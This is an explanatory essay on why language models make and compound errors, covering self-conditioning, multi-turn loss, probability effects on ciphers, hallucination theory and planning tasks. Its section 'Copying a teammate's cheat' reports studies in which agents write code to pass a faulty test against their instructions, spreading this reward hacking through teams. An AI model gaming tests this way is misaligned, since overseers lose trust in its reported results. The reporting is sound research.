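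### Why thinking models escaped

The prediction failed for the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models also write one token at a time, so writing that way cannot be enough to produce self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than continue the context plausibly. Or the models may work on each turn independently because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models didn't need those answers, because they could recompute the total from the dictionary and all the user's words, which were still in the context.

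One test supports the second explanation. A model without thinking kept going for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns, a change that involved no reinforcement learning.

Prompting Google's Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. This does not establish that only reinforcement learning can remove it, because the Gemma models differed from the models trained that way in two respects. They lacked the training, and their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context. When the researchers deleted that reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether, despite being instructed to reason step by step. They followed the format of their own previous replies, which is a clear case of continuing the context.

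Showing thinking models mistakes is a better way to distinguish the explanations. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of these models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% with no wrong solution to 41% with one and 30% with two. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong generally did not restore accuracy. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong one than attempts they made without seeing it.

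Reinforcement learning did not make Qwen3-32B immune to errors it had to read. This favours the second explanation for the running sum, where the model could ignore the errors. Stronger models were affected much less. With two wrong solutions in context, GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 86% on the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 95%. Training may therefore protect a model even when it reads the errors, although we can't tell from these results which part of the training is responsible.

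Thinking can also help a model recover from errors in its current answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often.

People are also influenced by wrong answers they have seen, even after learning the answers are wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The smart-human description therefore predicts some of what Cheng and colleagues found, so their result barely favours one description over the other. The running sum distinguishes them better, because people usually get more accurate at a simple repetitive task with practice.

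The simplest remedy is often to hide the failed attempt from the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models often wrote nearly the same program again after seeing their own failed one. Asking them to reflect on the failure first helped somewhat, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.1 percentage points lower with reflection than when it started again without the failed program. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions with mistakes in the context, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes.

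### How many steps fit in one turn

Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. Among the thinking models of September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

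Applying the (1 − e)ⁿ formula to these results gives about one fatal error in every 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in every 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models were right on more than 99.9% of steps, but GPT-5 could handle five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet. Both could check their work before replying, so they may have made many more errors and corrected them.

### When the mistake is also in the world

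An agent's mistakes can change files, databases and bookings, whereas errors in a running sum stay in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

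These figures are weak evidence because the researchers classified the failures by hand and had no matching runs with a clean history for comparison. An agent may repeat a useless search because earlier useless searches are in its context, or because it can't generate a better one.

In a controlled experiment, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*) stopped an agent after it had stored a wrong value in a planning task, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over with either the original history or an edited one. With the original history, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the first agent storing the correct value, the score fell to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan. A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised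 the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful information.

The models seem to have used the history as a guide to what remained to be done. If they had merely continued or copied what they saw, the cleaned history should have helped, since it contained the right value and no visible error. The note may also have had an advantage because it came as a message from the user.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether a change to a database had happened. When it had not, agents completed 28% of tasks after a receipt reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change had happened, they completed 49% after a success receipt and 38% after a failure receipt. Deleting errors from an agent's history is therefore safe only if someone also repairs the effects of those errors.

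### Getting lost in conversation

Ordinary conversations also fill a model's context with its own mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing Python functions and database queries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

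Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score was 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Giving them all the pieces together in a list lowered the score by only about 5%, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on their guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. The two thinking models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

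One remedy they tested gives a rough idea of how much the model's earlier answers contribute. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message and, according to the 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' paper, told the model that its previous solutions were wrong. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, compared with 91 when it received the same list in a new conversation. Collecting the information in one place therefore recovered a little over half of the loss. The rest apparently came from the earlier conversation, although that included the user's messages as well as the model's mistakes.

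Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants. This fits the early guesses, since a model that took the first message as a complete request would try to answer it. It fits less well with the fact that performance stays lower after the request is restated in full, because by then the request is clear.

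Training can remove most of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to respond to a task split across several turns as they already did when given the whole task at once. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-turn scores on the split tasks.

Newer commercial models have improved less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on the Python tasks. Thinking may help more than it did in 2025. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a different test of long dialogues, turning thinking on raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points.

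### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that work in teams can also read each other's mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

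These agents might have been continuing a pattern, or they might have inferred from the acceptance that cheating was allowed. The main evidence for continuation is that rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Some of those agents would probably have cheated without seeing a cheat, since between 6% and 44% of agents cheated when the record was empty, depending on whether their instructions mentioned how work was accepted.

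That dependence on the instructions is hard to explain as continuation. When there was no cheat in the context to continue, adding one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. In a different experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though the obvious continuation was another honest failure. None of the agents with an empty record cheated. Agents were also slightly less likely to copy a cheat presented as their own earlier work than the same cheat presented as a teammate's (72 of 84, compared with all 84). If self-conditioning were the main cause, the model's own work should have had at least as much influence as a teammate's.

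Permission doesn't explain everything either, since most agents copied cheats labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that an agent whose honest code has failed also learns from the recorded cheat how to pass. This would explain why even an anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign that anyone had accepted it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. The agents that cheated in that experiment all wrote their own code, so they were not copying word for word. Most likely, the example showed agents what would work, and the label changed how willing they were to use it.

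The effect of a warning also depended on the label. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning from an honest teammate. When the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Although no submission was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of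 the influence depended on having the full conversation in the context.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It had the same kind of record in its context, so the difference in behavior must come from what the models had learned. Other Anthropic models may not behave the same way, since a separate study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

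Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. Cheating also spread without a planted example in a Google DeepMind project with 100 agents, through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Outside controlled experiments, it is difficult to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents used exploits that others had suggested on a message board, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

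## Probable answers, rare answers and unknown answers

Self-conditioning comes from the text in a model's context, but the model's training text also affects where it makes mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed predicting these effects by inferring a model's quirks from the problem it was trained to solve, as biologists infer an animal's quirks from the problems its ancestors faced.

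Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and retrieves them months later. It should need a better memory for places than its relative the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds, and experiments show that it has one. The same reasoning can explain faults. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and standing upright strains it, which is one reason people get lower back pain. We would have no reason to expect this if we considered only what people use their backs for today.

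Alexander used the same analogy to argue that a training objective doesn't tell us what a network is doing when it solves a problem. The two arguments are compatible, because training can leave a network with weaknesses even if the objective doesn't tell us how the network solves problems.

### Why a probable answer should be easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". To decode either word, we move each letter back 13 places, regardless of how often the word appears in writing.

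It may make a difference to a system that learned to predict text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product of two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how likely the coded text would be if this output were the original message. The second is how common the output is as a piece of text. Suppose a model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and the last coded word is "bjy", which stands for "owl". In that position, "own" might be 10,000 times as common as "owl". If the model knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for "own", so "owl" is still more probable. But if the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that "own" would be coded as "bjy", then "own" is ten times as probable as "owl". If that chance is one in a million, "owl" is 100 times as probable as "own".

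The prediction therefore also assumes that the model has learned the task imperfectly. If so, accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is probable text, and this effect should shrink as the model gets better at the task. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it computed the two factors separately.

GPT-4 wrote "own" when given this sentence. The sentence came from a set in which each had an unlikely word in place of a likelier one that differed by a letter or two. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one. Random errors in decoding letters would rarely produce the likelier word.

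McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because the training text contains more examples of the common ones.

### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

To vary how probable the answer was, the researchers took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices. They made a second set by using another language model to replace words with less likely ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13, but 13% of the shuffled ones.

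To vary how common the task was, they tried all 25 possible shifts on the ordinary sentences, always telling the model which shift to use and giving an example. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and about 50% with a shift of 13. With every other shift it scored below 3%. For example, it decoded a shift-12 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The three shifts it handled best are also the most common in a large sample of web text. A shift of one is the simplest example of the code, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers.

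This result counts against describing a model as a smart human, because a person who can shift letters by one place and by three can surely shift them by two, where GPT-4 scored 2%. McCoy and colleagues do expect that people would also misread "owl" as "own" in the earlier sentence. The researchers did not test people on these tasks, so the comparison rests on common sense.

Rot-13 also lets researchers test whether the output affects accuracy more than the input does. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right when decoding them into English and 21% when encoding them into gibberish.

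In the counting task, the models had to count the letters or words in a list of up to 100. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list had 30 letters and 17% when it had 29. People write "30" more often than "29". Large numbers also tend to be rarer than small ones, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours to keep the average size the same. Accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers.

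The sorting tasks are perhaps the most convincing evidence, because the theory also correctly predicted where there would be little difference. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. For numbers, descending order is only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order, and GPT-4's scores for the two were close, at 80% and 82%.

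Some results fit less well. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents than the sample. The probability of the input also had small and inconsistent effects in most tasks.

These scores come from June 2023 models that had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, decoding improved considerably, but common shifts and probable sentences remained easier. McCoy and colleagues had claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them.

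### A thinking model on the same tasks

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early thinking model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on some of the same tasks. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. So o1 did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on ordinary ones, but probability still affected its accuracy.

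The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1. In one pair of tasks, the model had to form a word from the first letters of a list of words, which is common, or from the second letters, which is rare. GPT-4 had scored 76% on the common task and 3% on the rare one, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores can't show which version of a task is harder, so the researchers made two of the tasks more difficult. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded probable sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did worse with a shift of 12 when the sentences were less probable.

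Even where accuracy was equal, o1 often wrote more hidden reasoning for the rare version of a task. For instance, it used far more tokens to combine second letters than first letters. A thinking model may therefore take longer and cost more to run on an unfamiliar task without making more errors.

Reinforcement learning thus reduced the sensitivity to probability without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some sensitivity remains because the model still generates its reasoning from a distribution that favours probable text, and because, when choosing between lines of reasoning, it may select the one that ends in a more plausible answer. They propose letting models pass such work to a component that doesn't use probability, such as a Python interpreter.

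### Breaking real ciphers in 2026

Agents now have that component. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how OpenAI's model broke a message encrypted on a German Enigma machine. The user had only asked it to try to break any of the unsolved messages on a website. The model picked a promising one, guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row, and wrote software to simulate the machine and search for a key that fit. The software found one. Such a program substitutes letters equally well whether the message is a common phrase or nonsense.

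People using AI cracked many other old ciphers within weeks. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours and needed to learn very little about codebreaking, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work from.

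These successes show that language models can be useful for ciphers, despite GPT-4's 13%. But they don't test the prediction about probable answers, because breaking a cipher is a different task from decoding one with a known key. A codebreaker without the key has to judge whether a candidate solution reads like a real message, and P(output) is what matters for that judgment. The preference for probable text that misled GPT-4 about the owl therefore helps here.

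Historical ciphers also suit agents because proposed solutions can be checked. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) lists conditions under which current models do best, including digitised data and problems that custom software can help with. He thinks the most important condition is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. An agent can discard a hundred failed keys and report the one that works. The news reports describe the successes but don't give the number of failed attempts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent would break a cipher chosen at random.

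### Answers the model never learned

A language model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning carefully or running a Python program. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the birth dates of public figures. It was right 99% of the time for the people who appear most often in web text, and 23% of the time for those who appear least often. For example, it said Jacques Hanegraaf was born on November 16, 1960, but he was born on December 14, 1960.

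The score was low because a model can't recall what it has hardly seen, but that doesn't explain why it gave a date at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues explain them in two parts, one about pretraining and one about the incentives that follow it.

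For the first part, they show that a well-trained base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none. They do this by comparing two problems: generating valid statements, and classifying statements as valid or not. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. We use the language model as a classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

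generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration, explained below.

To prove this, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors. The model gives each of those a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with a probability of more than f. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects a fraction g of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects have a total probability of at least g. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives at least about f + g, which is twice the classification error, because errors and true statements each make up half of the test.

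If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, no classifier can distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so a model that generates dates for such birthdays has to make errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up. A weather forecaster would pass a similar test if their average forecast was a 30% chance of rain and it rained on 30% of days. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to lower the loss, and if the total probability of the accepted statements were too high or too low, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss.

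Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the text answers 80% of birthday questions with a date and the rest with "I don't know". When asked about someone it knows nothing about, a calibrated model will give a date about 80% of the time, and 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong. Always saying "I don't know" would prevent these errors, but it would predict the text badly and so increase the loss.

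Kalai and colleagues emphasise that none of this depends on producing one word at a time. The same bound applies to a system that generates whole documents at once, as long as it is trained to match the distribution of real text. Invented facts are therefore evidence about what I earlier called the training claim, not the output claim.

### Facts that appear only once

The theory also implies that if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. In this case, about 20% of any further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has not seen.

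The exact theorem is weaker than this summary:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training statements. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound puts the error rate at at least about 8% for a million birthday statements and 18% for a hundred million.

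The number applies to an actual model only if the facts follow no pattern and people ask about them in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors. An agent that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory, and it could look up every birthday in McCoy and colleagues' test on Wikipedia.

The original version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, also defines truth in a peculiar way. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that version is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 version allows any set of statements to count as errors, provided that the training text contains none of them. Real training text contains many errors, so real base models may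 well do worse than the bound.

### Why models go on guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring.

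*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, expands the argument. One of its examples is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

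They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard position would reject it. When the questions stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the same method improved every model's score at every penalty above zero.

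This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix. It is weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason deployed models guess, because no model in the experiment was trained under different incentives. The results suggest that models also guess for some other reason. Without the fix, the models abstained more when the instructions set a higher penalty for wrong answers, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of three means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong.

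### Calibration before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues reproduce two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the probabilities the model gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were correct. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. The model was noticeably less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

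A model has to lose some calibration to avoid inventing facts. A base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but when the system draws one of those dates, the user sees an answer with no sign of doubt. To avoid the error, the model has to say "I don't know" more often than real text does, which makes it a worse predictor of text. Users need a model to answer when it is likely to be right and abstain when it isn't, and a good match between token probabilities and text doesn't guarantee that.

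Asking a model about its own uncertainty did not work well in 2023. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, deciphering and word-swapping tasks, and asked it after each one how difficult the question had been. GPT-4 rated all fifteen questions one out of ten, the easiest possible rating.

Recent models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The website Live in the Future lists results from spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly and declined to answer about 6%.

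All three models began by learning to predict text, and they had similar scores on a general index of ability, so neither explains the gap between 36% and 86%. Differences in post-training are the most likely cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain.

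### Which errors the training objective predicts

The training objective is most useful for predicting which of two matched tasks is harder for a model. That prediction held for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, even though changes in size and training greatly changed their scores. It applies when the model sometimes fails the tasks and the two versions differ only in how probable the answer is or how common the task is. Few pairs of real jobs are matched so closely. A rare job may be safer to give an agent than a common one if a program can check only the rare job's result.

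The objective also gives some guidance about where to look for errors. In one of the 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". An agent copying an unusual surname or product code might make the same kind of substitution, although copying visible text is much easier than deciphering it. Having a program copy such strings would be sensible. An agent's unsupported statements about obscure people also deserve more suspicion than those about famous ones.

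Nobody could have predicted from the training objective that accuracy on improbable sentences would be 13% for GPT-4 and 47% for o1. The seen-once bound gives a minimum error rate based on the training text, but it applies only to a calibrated base model answering from memory. Developers train models further before deploying them and often give them search tools, and either change can bring the error rate below that minimum.

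## Evidence that models plan ahead

Pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, so it seems natural to expect that the model won't plan beyond the next token. Such a model would start a sentence without planning how it might end, and an agent built on it would take a first step without accounting for where that step leads.

This prediction also assumes that the network cannot learn much from being rewarded for looking ahead. Next-token training on ordinary text provides some of this reward, because the next token sometimes depends on later ones. For example, a writer choosing between "a" and "an" needs some idea of the word that follows.

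### A task that ordinary training fails to teach

The best evidence for that assumption comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. It uses a path-star graph, in which several arms extend from a start node, each an unbranched chain of nodes. The model receives the start node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections. It has to write the path from the start to the goal.

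Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms: 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6. The model reads the connections in a random order, such as:

2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 4→9, 5→10, 8→2

If the start is 4 and the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Only the first step involves a choice. A person would probably begin at 7, see that 2 leads to it and that 8 leads to 2, and conclude that the first step is 8.

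Under teacher forcing, however, the model predicts each node from the correct nodes before it:

| Correct path so far | Next node | What the model needs to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | The whole arm, traced back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | The connection 8→2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | The connection 2→7 |

The last two predictions require only a single lookup and no knowledge of the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, those two nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so they provide almost no further training signal. On the remaining node, the first step, a model that guesses among the three arms has a loss of 1.10, and it can do better only by learning to trace the whole path back from the goal.

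Learning the trace all at once is hard because a partly correct method is no better than guessing. Suppose the trace takes four steps, and at each step the network could learn any of ten operations, only one of which is right. Only one of the 10,000 combinations finds the correct arm. If training rewarded each step separately, 40 trials would be enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

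The researchers trained transformers and a recurrent model called Mamba on up to 200,000 such graphs, until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there, which shows that the models had learned the shortcut.

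In this failure, the model goes wrong at the first step and then follows the wrong path without further mistakes, so its errors don't compound as they do in LeCun's argument.

Training the models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, solved the problem, because every step is then a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict all the nodes at once, with meaningless symbols in place of the correct earlier nodes, which removes the shortcut. By Frydenlund's count, this method worked in 5 of 15 experiments. In most of the others, the models could not fit the training examples. Where it worked, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model was learning to trace the path backwards.

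### What makes the task hard

Training a model to predict just one extra token can be enough for it to learn a planning task. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used graphs with two paths of five nodes each. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% no matter how many examples they added. Training the model to predict the next two tokens raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, although the model still wrote one token at a time during testing.

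They worked out why in a simplified two-layer network. The extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads to it. Without the extra prediction, the two layers have to learn their parts together from one weak signal.

Multi-token training also helped on some harder puzzles. In 3-SAT, the solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where the solver has to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

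Results depend on how a model is trained to predict several tokens ahead. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), standard multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five arms of length five, but training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), another version of multi-token prediction solved several path-star graphs. Multi-token training is already in commercial use. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's developers adopted it, so that model learned to predict more than the next token even in pretraining.

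*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that ordinary next-token training can also succeed if the examples are more varied. Frydenlund tried replacing some of the correct earlier nodes with random ones, sometimes naming a node in the middle of an arm as the goal, and mixing arms of different lengths. Each change let small transformers learn the task on small graphs. When the goal is only two nodes away, a model can learn to trace a short path and later extend it to longer ones. The original task has no such easy examples, because every arm has the same length and the goal is always at the end.

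Some of these successful versions still allowed the shortcut, so removing it is not essential. In his 2024 experiments, Frydenlund trained models to predict only the first node, which leaves no shortcut to learn, and they failed in every run. The shortcut hinders learning indirectly, by using up examples from which models could have learned the trace.

Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the model had to begin by pairing the first node of every arm with the last. It learned to write the correct first nodes but could not match them to the ends of their arms, even though the pairing requires no choice between arms. The models apparently had trouble following a chain of connections without writing it down. But his remedies stopped working as the graphs grew, and he tested only very small networks, so the result does not guarantee that large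 models learn to trace long chains.

Ordinary text resembles Frydenlund's varied examples more than it resembles the original task. Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires looking one word ahead, while preparing a rhyme may require looking a whole line ahead. Pretraining plausibly teaches the short cases first and some longer ones later. Researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out whether it does.

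### How researchers trace a model's computation

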